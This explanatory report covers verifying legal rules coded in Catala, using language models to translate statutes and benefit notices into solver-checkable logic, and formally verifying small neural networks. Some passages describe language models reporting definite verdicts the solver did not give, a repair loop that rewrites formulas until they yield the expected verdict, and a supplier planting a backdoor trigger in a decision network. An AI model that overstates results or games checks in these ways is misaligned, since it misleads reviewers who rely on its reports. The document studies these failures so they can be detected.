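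Logicians describe rules with exceptions in default logic, where a conclusion holds unless something blocks it. A new fact can therefore invalidate a conclusion, which can never happen in standard logic. For example, a seller who has lived in her home for three years can keep the profit tax-free, but not if it turns out that she sold another home under the same rule last year. Researchers who translated the British Nationality Act into a logic programming language in 1986 ran into this kind of reasoning in its provisions on abandoned infants. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky has since argued that a version of default logic with priorities between rules suits statutes best.

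### Keeping the code beside the article

Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala around Lawsky's idea. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each article directly below it. A programmer can define a quantity once for the general rule and again for each exception, in the places where the law states them. The compiler combines these definitions when it translates the file into a program that a computer can run.

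Goutagny and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up income tax. Article 1 says that the tax is a percentage of income, and Article 2 sets the rate at 20%. Article 3 reduces it to 10% for low incomes, and Article 4 sets 15% for households with three or more children. The code below Article 3 is:

```
exception definition tax_rate
  under condition house.income <= $10,000
  consequence equals 10%
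```

The compiler combines Articles 2 to 4 into one expression, called a default term:

⟨ income ≤ 10,000 :− 10%, children ≥ 3 :− 15% | true :− 20% ⟩

The exceptions come before the vertical bar and the general rule after it. Each has a condition on the left and a value on the right, and "true" means that the general rule needs no special condition. The program evaluates the term as follows:

| Exceptions that apply | Result |
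|---|---|
| None | The general rule's value, or an error if its condition is false too |
| One | That exception's value |
| Two or more | A conflict |

Both exceptions apply to a household with an income of $9,000 and three children. It could owe $900 or $1,350, and the articles don't settle which, so the program reports a conflict. In an ordinary programming language, the program would have applied whichever exception the programmer had put first. The household would have received a plausible tax bill, and probably nobody would have noticed that the programmer had decided a legal question.

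Goutagny and colleagues want a lawyer to resolve the ambiguity. She might conclude from precedents that ambiguities should favour the taxpayer, which makes the rate 10%. The programmer then adds this priority to the code below Article 3, and the household owes $900.

### Finding a test for every path

It is easy to spot the conflict in a law with four articles, but not in one with hundreds of pages. Goutagny and colleagues therefore built CUTECat, a concolic execution tool for Catala. It starts with one household and solves for others that take different paths. With i for income and c for the number of children, four runs cover the example:

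| Path condition | Household tried | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| i ≤ 10,000 ∧ c < 3 | $0, no children | $0 |
| i ≤ 10,000 ∧ c ≥ 3 | $0, three children | conflict |
| i > 10,000 ∧ c < 3 | $10,000.01, two children | $2,000 |
| i > 10,000 ∧ c ≥ 3 | $10,000.01, three children | $1,500 |

The second household would owe nothing at either rate. Catala still reports a conflict, because it does so whenever two exceptions apply at the same time.

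A program without loops has only finitely many paths, so CUTECat can try to check them all. If it checks every path and finds no conflict, there is none. But it handles some calculations with lists and dates using only the values from the current run, so it can miss paths that depend on those calculations.

Lawyers have to compare the results with the law by hand, and an amount like $10,000.01 makes this tedious. For each new path, CUTECat therefore has the solver try multiples of 100, then multiples of 10, and finally whole numbers, until it finds a solution. In a test on part of the French housing benefits, 87% of the 17,435 test cases had only multiples of 100, and all but 30 had whole amounts. The extra attempts made the analysis about 4% slower.

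The made-up tax shows a disadvantage of round numbers. Article 3 gives the lower rate to people who earn "less than $10,000", while the code gives it to people who earn $10,000 or less. Someone who earns exactly $10,000 should pay $2,000, but the code calculates $1,000. None of the four test cases reveals the mistake, because the text and the code give the same results for incomes of $0 and $10,000.01. Replacing $10,000.01 with the rounder $11,000 moves the test even further from the boundary.

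A lawyer could find this error by reading the article and the code together, which Catala is meant to make easier. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 law students who had never programmed. They deliberately reversed one comparison in the code for part of Section 121, had the students read the code, and then gave them 15 minutes to ask questions. Seven students said they could certify that the code followed the law exactly, but only two of these seven noticed the error. Merigoux and colleagues consider this result very encouraging after a two-hour session, although five students were willing to certify code that was wrong.

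### The French housing benefits

The largest Catala program that Goutagny and colleagues tested implements the French housing benefits and has 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases for it in nearly seven hours, of which the solver took only about six minutes.

The tool found one conflict, between a rule for people who share a flat and a rule for people who rent a single bedroom. Both apply to someone who shares a bedroom with a roommate. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. They thought the situation was unlikely to arise and did not say which rule should apply.

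Some of the test cases were impossible, such as a household in both an overseas territory and housing zone 3. As far as Goutagny and colleagues know, all the overseas territories are in zone 2. Lawyers can help by telling the programmers which combinations to exclude.

Since this program was already mature, Goutagny and colleagues also made 20 faulty versions of it by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing the condition of a general rule. CUTECat found all 20 errors, in about half a second on average. However, all 20 lead to a conflict or leave a case without a rule, which is what the tool looks for. If a programmer types a rate of 12% instead of 10%, the program still returns an amount, and only someone who knows the right amount will notice.

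A lawyer who spent one minute checking the amount in each test case would need more than 3,100 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Programmers can still use the test cases without a lawyer. They can rerun them after an amendment to see whose benefits have changed, or use them to check the compiler. Merigoux and colleagues proved the core steps of the translation correct, but while working on CUTECat, Goutagny and colleagues found that programs translated into Python sometimes rounded numbers differently. They reported the problem and contributed a fix.

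### Testing without the right answers

Metamorphic testing can find wrong tax amounts even when the tester doesn't know the right ones. She compares the program's results for similar taxpayers. For example, she might check that a family doesn't owe more because it has another child.

Suppose the programmer had resolved the conflict in the made-up tax the other way, by giving priority to the rule for large families. A household with an income of $9,000 and two children would owe $900. With a third child, it would owe $1,350. The test would fail, even though nobody had specified what either household should pay.

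Saeid Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues applied this method to an open-source program for preparing US tax returns, in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022). They argue that American law requires similar treatment of similar taxpayers, so comparisons between taxpayers are a natural way to specify what the software should do. With legal and tax experts, they wrote such comparisons for the earned income tax credit, credits for children and other dependants, and education credits, then checked whether the program satisfied them for randomly generated taxpayers. They found missing eligibility conditions in updated versions of the program and unreliable results for amounts close to zero.

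The comparisons have to follow from the law, because common sense can be misleading. Under the made-up tax, a childless household that earns $10,000 keeps $9,000, but one that earns $10,100 pays 20% on all of it and keeps only $8,080. A program that follows the law would therefore fail a test that assumes earning more never leaves a household with less money. Comparisons can also miss errors, since a program that charged 21% instead of 20% would pass the test with the third child.

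Testing covers only the pairs that someone tries, but a solver can check all possible pairs at once, with a query like the one about two benefit applicants who differ only in gender. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* presented a prototype that translates the French income tax code into logic and uses Z3 to derive general properties of the tax. Economists could use such properties to study how the tax redistributes income.

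Comparing two independent programs also works when the correct answers aren't known. Merigoux and colleagues wrote a Catala program for French family benefits, based on the 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders that define them. Its results agreed with the official online simulator in all the cases they could compare. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found that it left out an exception. High-income families receive lower benefits, but this reduction does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers then added the exception.

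The agency does not calculate payments with the simulator, so the mistake could have misled families about their entitlement without changing what they received. The ordinary comparisons had not found the mistake, but concolic execution of the Catala program might have, because the exception creates its own path and a test case for that path would have given different results in the two programs.

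Coding the law can also reveal mistakes in the law itself. While working on the housing benefits, Merigoux's team noticed that an executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and that a table of parameters was missing. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that the government corrected both in July 2022.

### Explaining a decision article by article

A French agency must publish its software's code and a summary, and give people a detailed, readable explanation of each decision the software makes about them. Merigoux told the 2023 seminar that Könighofer and colleagues documented that he and his colleagues had looked at all the government systems that should provide such an explanation and found none that did.

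This is difficult for the housing benefits because the published code does not show which article of law each line implements, and the two-page summary omits too much to explain an individual case. The agency's code for its benefits is in COBOL, an old programming language, and Merigoux puts it at 6.9 million lines. In another talk, Merigoux (2022) says the agency also calculates housing benefits with a second system, whose code is unpublished and in a proprietary language.

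In a Catala program, each definition belongs to an article, so the computer can record which articles it used. Merigoux's team has built a prototype that turns such records into explanations. Under the made-up tax, a household with an income of $30,000 and three children could receive this explanation: "Your tax is a percentage of your income (Article 1). The general rate is 20% (Article 2), but your rate is 15% because you have three children (Article 4). You owe $4,500." A household that disagrees can see which article to read and which figure to dispute. A counterfactual explanation would show what would have changed the result, but not the legal basis for it.

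Such an explanation is reliable only if the agency also makes its decisions with the Catala program. As long as a COBOL program determines the payments, the Catala program can only explain what a payment should have been. If the actual payment differs, the claimant has good reason to complain.

The benefits agency also uses a statistical model to choose which households to check for errors and fraud. In a court case about this model, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) wrote that the agency had published a new version on 15 January 2026. Five days later, the agency was still arguing for secrecy about the source code of the system in dispute. Catala would not help much in checking this model, because no article of law defines the risk score a household should have.

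### From research project to public service

French agencies have tried Catala, mainly as an experiment. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reported in March that the project had carried out two proofs of concept, one with the benefits agency and one with the tax authority. The Catala software page describes the language as a research project.

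The tax authority has gone further with Mlang, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers. Mlang translates the authority's existing tax software from the authority's own programming language into modern languages such as Python. The researchers tested it against the authority's private test cases, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reported that the authority was officially moving its production system to Mlang. It was probably easier to adopt than Catala because the authority could keep the rules it had already coded. But Mlang does not show whether those rules match the statute.

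The amount of work does not seem prohibitive. Merigoux says that coding the rules for housing benefits took about 50 hours of programming with a lawyer and 120 hours of legal research and other tasks. The program is about 7,000 lines long. But it was a research version covering one group of benefits, and an agency would also have to connect the program to its databases and update it whenever the law changes.

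### When coding the law means interpreting it

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can translate a law into code without interpreting it. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review by a research project on computational law, points out that the people who write the code usually have no authority to decide what the law means. Others may still treat their program as the law. The review also criticises the Catala project's stated aim of "semantic equivalence with the law itself", because the meaning of a law does not come from a single text. For example, a court can change how a provision applies even though its wording stays the same.

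Section 121 of the US tax code requires "2 years or more" of residence, which the Catala version encodes as at least 730 days. This is a choice about how to count, since two calendar years can have 731 days. A Treasury regulation accepts either 730 days or 24 full months, but a programmer working only from the statute wouldn't know that.

Catala's developers accept much of this. Goutagny and colleagues write that translating a law into code means interpreting it, and that the interpretation can be wrong. The Catala handbook says that lawyers should decide what the program does and advises caution about automating anything other than taxes and benefits.

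An agency that pays benefits to millions of people needs software, though, and any software contains interpretations of the law. Those in the COBOL program are much harder to find. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat Catala code as the law, but not a reason to prefer ordinary code. A solver's proof about a Catala program shows what follows from one interpretation, which a lawyer can read next to the article and disagree with.

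The tools find only some of the places where the law needs interpreting, because they detect cases that no rule covers and exceptions that conflict, but not vague words. Article 4 of the made-up tax applies to someone "in charge of" three or more children. If one of three children spends every other week with another parent, someone has to decide whether to enter two or three. The program receives only the number, so no test case will reveal this ambiguity.

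Even when a tool finds a conflict, there may be nobody to resolve it. The authorities gave no answer about tenants who share a bedroom, so the program stops with an error in those cases. An agency that used the program could send them to a caseworker, who would have to interpret the law without guidance. It could also let the programmers choose a rule, but they would then be deciding how much rent support these tenants get, at least until a tenant went to court.

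## Can language models turn legal text into rules that a solver can check?

Coding the law by hand is slow and expensive. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that Direct File, the US tax authority's free filing service, took more than two years and $16 million to build. A language model can draft a formal version of a legal rule in under a minute. Researchers call this autoformalisation, the automatic translation of natural-language text into formal logic or code.

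In most designs, a language model translates the statute and the facts of a case into logic, and a solver reasons over the result. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) adopts the slogan "LLM proposes, verifier disposes" from AI for mathematics. The verifier can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas match the law.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines what a correct translation would be. Write ⟦η⟧ for the cases that a text η is meant to allow, and ⟦ψ⟧ for the cases that a formula ψ does allow:

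- ψ is sound if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, so that it allows nothing unintended.
- ψ is complete if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, so that it allows everything intended.

If a benefit is meant for people with an income of 1,500 or less, the formula "income < 1500" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out people who earn exactly 1,500. The formula "income ≤ 1600" is complete but unsound, because it also includes people who earn too much. ("Sound" and "complete" have different meanings in program analysis.) No software can check either property, because only the person who wants the translation knows what the text is supposed to mean.

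### Checking the reasons in a benefit notice

CalFresh is California's food assistance programme. When a county approves, refuses, cuts or ends someone's benefits, it must send a notice that explains the legal basis. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the reasons in such a notice agree with the law. The system examines only the notice, so it works the same way whether a program or a caseworker made the decision.

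The system extracts terms such as "household" and "gross income" from the state's manual of CalFresh regulations and merges near-duplicates to form a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's o1 model then translates each provision into a logical rule using only that vocabulary, and the system stores the rule with its citation.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla drew their cases from 50 appeal decisions in a public registry, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They did not have the original files, so they reconstructed the notice's explanation, the outcome and the facts from each decision. The o1 model translates the explanation into the same vocabulary. A solver then checks whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns an unsatisfiable core, and the stored citations show which provisions are involved.

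In one case from 2020, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man who lived alone, because his gross income was over the limit. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, which makes $2,678.41. The limit in the worked example is $2,082. With g for gross income, L for the limit and e for "eligible", the main formulas are:

- Rule (§63-409.111): g > L → ¬e
- Facts: g = 2,678.41 ∧ L = 2,082
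- Outcome: ¬e

The solver returns *sat*. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then reverse only the outcome, to e, as if the county had approved benefits because the man earned too much. The rule and the facts together require ¬e, so the solver returns *unsat*, and the core points to §63-409.111.

They did the same with all 50 cases. The system classified about 98% of the original and reversed notices correctly, and all its errors concerned student status. It was worse at singling out the right provision. The F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous provisions, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the core consistently included the right provision. If so, a score of 0.51 means that about two-thirds of the provisions it listed for income cases were superfluous.

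All the violations in this experiment were artificial, and a human reader would easily notice most of them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla conclude that the method reveals violations even in explanations that look reasonable, but they did not test it on any real notice known to be faulty.

### Consistent with the law, or required by it?

A result of *sat* means only that the reasons and the outcome are consistent with the encoded law. Suppose the man's income had been $1,900 and the county had ended his benefits anyway, with the same explanation. The condition g > L would be false, so the rule would not determine whether he was eligible. The solver would find no contradiction and return *sat*, even though the notice is wrong.

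This happens because the worked example encodes the explanation as a general rule, "income over the limit means not eligible", which is the same as the legal rule. If the system also encoded the claim that this man's income was over the limit, the solver would find that the claim contradicts the $1,900. But a notice can contain no contradictions and still fail to justify the outcome.

The stronger property is entailment, meaning that the law and the facts require the outcome. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard test. Premises P entail a conclusion H if P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable, and contradict it if P ∧ H is unsatisfiable. Otherwise the relation is neutral. Reversing the outcome of a notice therefore tests for entailment. In the San Diego case, the *unsat* result proves that the encoded rule required the county to end the benefits, which the original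 *sat* result did not show.

A reviewer should run both queries:

| Outcome in the notice | Opposite outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *sat* | *unsat* | The encoded law requires the outcome. |
| *sat* | *sat* | The encoded law allows either outcome. |
| *unsat* | *sat* | The encoded law requires the opposite. |
| *unsat* | *unsat* | The rules and facts contradict each other. |

The second row is not always a sign of a mistake, because some provisions leave the decision to a caseworker.

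For these queries, the reviewer has to leave the notice's own reasoning out of the premises. Otherwise, if a county wrote that it had ended the man's benefits because he owned a bicycle, the language model would translate this into a rule that bicycle owners are not eligible, and the solver would prove that the outcome follows.

### What the translation left out

The hearing record for the San Diego case, which Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reprint, includes legal provisions that the formal rule omits. The ordinary income limit for one person was $1,354, while the $2,082 limit applied to households with a status called modified categorical eligibility. The regulations also exempt some households from the gross income test, including those with an elderly or disabled member, but the formal rule has no such exception. If the man had been disabled, the solver would still have concluded that his income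 made him ineligible.

The formal version also omits the man's argument that his unemployment benefit should not count as income. He accepted the amounts, but testified that someone had told him the benefit would not count. Without it, he would have been well below both limits. The county won because the benefit does count under a separate regulation. The solver received the total of $2,678.41 as a fact, so it did not check whether the benefit belonged in it.

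One of the printed rules is simply wrong. The regulation says that a student must meet at least one exemption to be eligible. The formal version is:

student → exemption

This says that every student has an exemption and does not mention eligibility at all. For a student without one, the rule contradicts the facts, so the solver returns *unsat* whether the county approves or refuses the benefits. It would flag a correct refusal as unlawful. The rule should have been:

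student ∧ ¬exemption → ¬e

Running both queries would have revealed this error, because both would have returned *unsat*. The missing exception for disabled people would still have gone unnoticed, because the income rule is consistent even though it is incomplete.

### Tax returns with known answers

Tax calculations are a better test of translation because researchers can compare the results with known amounts. Han and colleagues had language models translate 26 federal and state tax forms, with their instructions, into more than 10,000 lines of code. Each calculated cell of a form becomes a small function in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. The system runs the functions on completed tax returns, finds the cells with wrong values, and asks the model to rewrite only those functions. The researchers then test the program on accountant-prepared returns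 that the system has not used for repairs.

GPT-6 with web search did best of the models without a program, getting 66% of the 2025 returns right. With checking and repair, its program scored 100% on the 51 held-out returns. The two figures are only roughly comparable because, judging by the percentages, the tests used different numbers of returns.

Most of this improvement came from writing a program at all. GPT-6's first drafts, before any repair, scored 95% for 2025 and 100% for 2024. Repair helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score on the 2025 returns from 17.5% to 95%. On the 2024 returns, its score rose only from 29% to 35%, because the model never managed to code the line that calculates the refund. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher for 2025 with ordinary debugging of the whole program (95%) than with repair of single cells (85%).

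A program with a perfect score can still contain errors, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 random cells from Claude Opus 5.5's programs and compared them with the reference code for all inputs. An AI agent proved in Lean that 43 were equivalent and found counterexamples for the other seven. In one, the model's code looked for the spouse's date of birth under a label without its colon, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. Six of the seven differences were the model's mistakes, and the other was a mistake in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

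Tax forms are also easier to translate than statutes, because the tax authority has already turned the law into steps that taxpayers can follow. If the authority misread the law when it wrote the form, the program will contain the same error.

### Translating the statute or only the facts

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) worked from the statute itself, using 100 invented cases under nine sections of the US tax code. The dataset's creators had edited those sections to remove ambiguities. The models either calculated the tax directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

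| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct calculation | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, translating statute and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, translating statute and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, translating facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, facts only, if a direct calculation agrees | 47 | 0 | 53 |

In the last two rows, people had already coded the statute, and the model also saw five similar cases with correct translations. This helped GPT-5 a lot. An agency also has to code the statute only once and can then apply it to every case.

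When GPT-5 had to code the statute as well as the facts, translation led it to give fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones. A wrong answer can be worse for a taxpayer than no answer. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each method would cost a company that took responsibility for its mistakes. They counted the full amount of any overpayment, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and, for each case without an answer, the $270 an average American spends on filing. When the models translated only the facts, GPT-5 would cost $16 per case and GPT-4.1 $248. GPT-4.1 got one more case right, but its mistakes were much more expensive.

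Requiring two methods to agree removed all of GPT-4.1's errors in this test, but left more than half of the cases for a person to handle. These models date from 2025, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones translate much better, at least from forms.

### Unstated assumptions and invented rules

Contracts and statutes rely on unwritten assumptions. Wang and colleagues took examples from a dataset of confidentiality agreements, in which people had judged whether a clause supports a given statement. When they applied the strict definition of entailment, they had to change 71 labels from "entailed" to "neutral". One clause, for example, allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. It follows that the recipient may not use it for any purpose not stated in the agreement, but only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

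A translator has to add some assumptions of this kind, and language models often added the wrong ones. When one model translated a clause about returning materials on request, it invented several extra rules, including obligations that would survive the end of the contract. The models also wrote faulty code for the solver. After three rounds of correction, the share of unusable translations ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 29% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

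Wang and colleagues also asked the models to work out from the formulas what verdict the solver would give. All five models sometimes reported a definite verdict, such as "entailed", when the solver's answer was "neutral". This happened in 15% of cases for the best model and in more than half for the worst. The models' verdicts were often more accurate than the solver's (83% against 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), because the models filled gaps in the formulas with plausible guesses. But an answer that relies on a guess is not a proof, so a reviewer needs to see the solver's own output.

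### When the expected verdict shapes the formula

An automated system can correct mistakes by rewriting its formulas after a failed check, but the process becomes circular if the system keeps rewriting them until it gets the expected verdict. Suppose the benefits agency refuses someone with an income of 1,400. A language model correctly translates the rule as "refuse if income > 1500", and the solver finds that the rule does not require this refusal. If the system treats that result as a translation error, the model may eventually write "refuse if income > 1300", and the solver will then prove that the refusal was required.

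In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) built a system with this weakness for financial law in Taiwan. They used 87 cases in which the regulator had imposed a penalty. For each case, the solver checks whether the law and the facts are compatible with no penalty. The expected answer is *unsat*, and if the solver returns *sat*, the system regenerates or adjusts the formulas until the solver returns *unsat*. The final *unsat* is therefore no evidence that the company broke the law. Since all the companies were penalised, a formula that penalised everybody would also pass this check.

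Human reviewers found that 86% of the code was correct at the first attempt. The system's later score of 100%, for finding changes that would avoid a penalty, is less informative because it was measured against the solver's own answers.

One of these suggested changes is doubtful. An insurer had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out, and the solver suggested carrying it out. According to the printed formulas, an insurer with so little capital must also remove the responsible persons and get approval for dealing with certain assets. The case description mentions neither requirement, so the system let the solver choose these values, and the solver could set them as if the insurer had met both. The result therefore shows only that carrying out the plan might have been enough.

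*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai et al., 2025) describes a similar loop for Chinese criminal law. One language model acts as prosecutor and another as defence lawyer, and each extracts facts and relevant statutes, which makes it less likely that both overlook the same point. If the solver finds a contradiction, the models have up to three rounds to remove it by revising or dropping the conflicting clauses. But prosecution and defence contradict each other in most trials, and a court has to decide who is right, so dropping a clause could remove the fact that the case depends on.

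Han and colleagues also repair their programs until the results match known answers. Their accuracy figures are still meaningful because they come from returns that the system did not use for repairs. A regulator could test a compliance system in the same way, with new cases that include companies it had cleared.

### Translating twice, and what a person must still check

Translating a rule more than once can reveal errors when there is no known correct translation to compare against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had a language model translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the two formulas were equivalent in 45% to 67% of cases before any repair, depending on the model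 and the area of law.

If the two formulas disagree, at least one translation went wrong, but they can also agree when both are wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too. Another language model compared the original rules with the English versions and found a serious difference in meaning for about 16% of the rules that had passed, against 29% of those that had failed. That model also makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate. Exceptions and thresholds that depend on another condition were among the hardest to translate, and both are common in benefit law.

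Two careful translations can also differ because the statute has two defensible readings. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, examined one such case under Section 121, the US tax rule on home sales. A man who has owned and lived in his house for years marries, and a year later the couple sell it because the wife's job has moved. The statute reduces the tax-free limit for people who had to move early, but it doesn't make clear which limit to reduce for a couple like this. Their limit is $500,000 under one reading and $375,000 under the other ($250,000 for him and half of that for her). With help from GPT-5, Yadamsuren and colleagues coded both readings, and the program reported a conflict whenever they gave different amounts. The program could not determine which reading was right, so a person had to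 know that the second is correct under a Treasury regulation.

A lawyer therefore still has to compare each formal rule with the provision and its exceptions, as with code that people write in Catala. She also has to check how the system classified the facts and which assumptions it added. To reduce this work, Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle a question the formulas leave open. The lawyer would then only have to accept or reject those assumptions. In the San Diego case, if the translation had kept the two sources of income separate, the lawyer would have had to decide whether unemployment benefit counts as income, which is what the man had disputed.

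## What can be proved about a decision model that was learned from data?

A lawyer can compare a coded rule with the statute behind it. A model that a lender fits to its past loans has no such text behind it, only the data and the numbers that training produced. Those numbers define an exact calculation, so a solver can answer questions about it. But the calculation may be too large to analyse, and it is often unclear what the right decision would be.

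### A small network with a flaw

Many learned models are neural networks, which consist of simple units. A common type of unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a lender's network has two such units. Income x and debt y each run from 0 to 1:

score = 2·max(0, x − y) − 3·max(0, x + y − 1)

The lender approves applicants who score at least 1.1.

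For any applicant, each unit is either on (its total is positive) or off. A combination of on and off is an activation pattern, and within one pattern the score is a simple sum:

| First unit | Second unit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| off (x ≤ y) | off (x + y ≤ 1) | 0 | refuse |
| on (x > y) | off (x + y ≤ 1) | 2x − 2y | approve if x − y ≥ 0.55 |
| off (x ≤ y) | on (x + y > 1) | 3 − 3x − 3y | refuse |
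| on (x > y) | on (x + y > 1) | 3 − x − 5y | approve if x + 5y ≤ 1.9 |

The patterns work like the paths of the benefit program, and the last one contains a flaw. There, the score falls as income rises. An applicant with a debt of 0.2 and an income of 0.8 scores 1.2 and gets the loan. If her income were 1.0, she would score 1.0 and the lender would refuse her. (The score also falls with income in the third row, but the lender refuses everyone there anyway.)

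To find the flaw, the analyst writes s for the score and asks for two applicants with the same debt, where the one with the higher income does worse:

s(x, y) ≥ 1.1 ∧ x′ > x ∧ s(x′, y) < 1.1

The solver returns *sat* and an example. She can also go through the patterns to find how far the flaw extends. It turns approvals into refusals only for debts above 0.18 and up to 0.225, so a tester who tried debts of 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 would miss it.

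### Why larger networks are harder

Two units have four patterns, and each extra unit can double the number. A network with 300 units could have 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Many patterns are impossible because the units share inputs, but a solver has to determine which ones.

Guy Katz and colleagues published an early exact solver, Reluplex, in 2017. It delays deciding whether a unit is on or off until the answer matters. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Some questions took seconds to answer, others took days, and a few runs never finished.

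The same paper showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that monotonicity (a higher income never hurts) and a form of fairness are exactly as hard to verify as the standard verification problem. Anyone can check a counterexample to such a claim by running the network, but proving that a claim is true may take exponentially long. Wurm also shows that existing checkers can check these properties without modification, once someone has encoded them suitably.

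A supplier could plant a backdoor in a network, such as a combination of values in unimportant fields that always leads to approval. To find one, a reviewer must look for a single trigger that works for every applicant. For triggers built from a fixed list of values, Wurm proves that no manageable number of ordinary robustness checks can replace this search, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong.

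### Bounds instead of patterns

Most current tools calculate bounds on the score rather than listing the patterns. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe the main methods in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, and the lender's network can illustrate them.

An applicant with an income of 0.85 and a debt of 0.05 scores 1.6 and gets the loan. Suppose the income figure could be wrong by up to 0.15 and the debt figure by up to 0.05, so that income x lies between 0.7 and 1 and debt y between 0 and 0.1. Could such errors have led to a refusal? This is a question about local robustness, which means that small changes to the applicant's figures don't change the decision.

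The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit. The first unit's output is at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the second's is at most 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.1. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is below 1.1, so the method can't rule out a refusal. But this calculation uses an income of 0.7 for the first unit and 1 for the second, and no applicant has both. The lowest score that anyone in this range can get is 1.2.

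A method called CROWN gets closer because it keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Write z for x + y − 1, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1. On that range, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line 0.25(z + 0.3), so

score ≥ 2(x − y) − 0.75(x + y − 0.7) = 1.25x − 2.75y + 0.525

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.7 and y = 0.1, where it is 1.125. That is above 1.1, so no error of this size could have led to a refusal.

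If the bounds are still too loose, a tool can split the range and compute bounds for each part. If it cuts the income range at 0.85, even the simple interval method gives at least 1.2 for each part. Tools that keep splitting will settle any question about a network like this one if they have enough time, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. If a tool stops early, the answer is "unknown", which doesn't show whether the model is faulty.

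Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the tool computes any bounds. They almost halved the memory each graphics processor needed for a network of this size by dividing the work between two of them.

### What the best tools could do in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by finding a proof or a counterexample. The table shows five of the problem sets. Parameters are the numbers set during training.

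| Networks | Parameters | Question | Time limit per problem | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice to the aircraft safe? | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Do rewordings get the same class? | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Can tiny changes to an image alter its class? | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
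| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can tiny changes to an image alter its class? | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Can changes to some or all pixels alter the class? | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

Tools now settle all the ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes, including those that once took days. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every problem for the largest network, though some of those problems involve changing only a single pixel. It failed on more than a third of the problems for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind large language models, multiply unknown quantities by each other, which makes good bounds harder to find. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the people who designed the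 transformer problems warn that these problems may not reveal when a tool claims more than it has proved.

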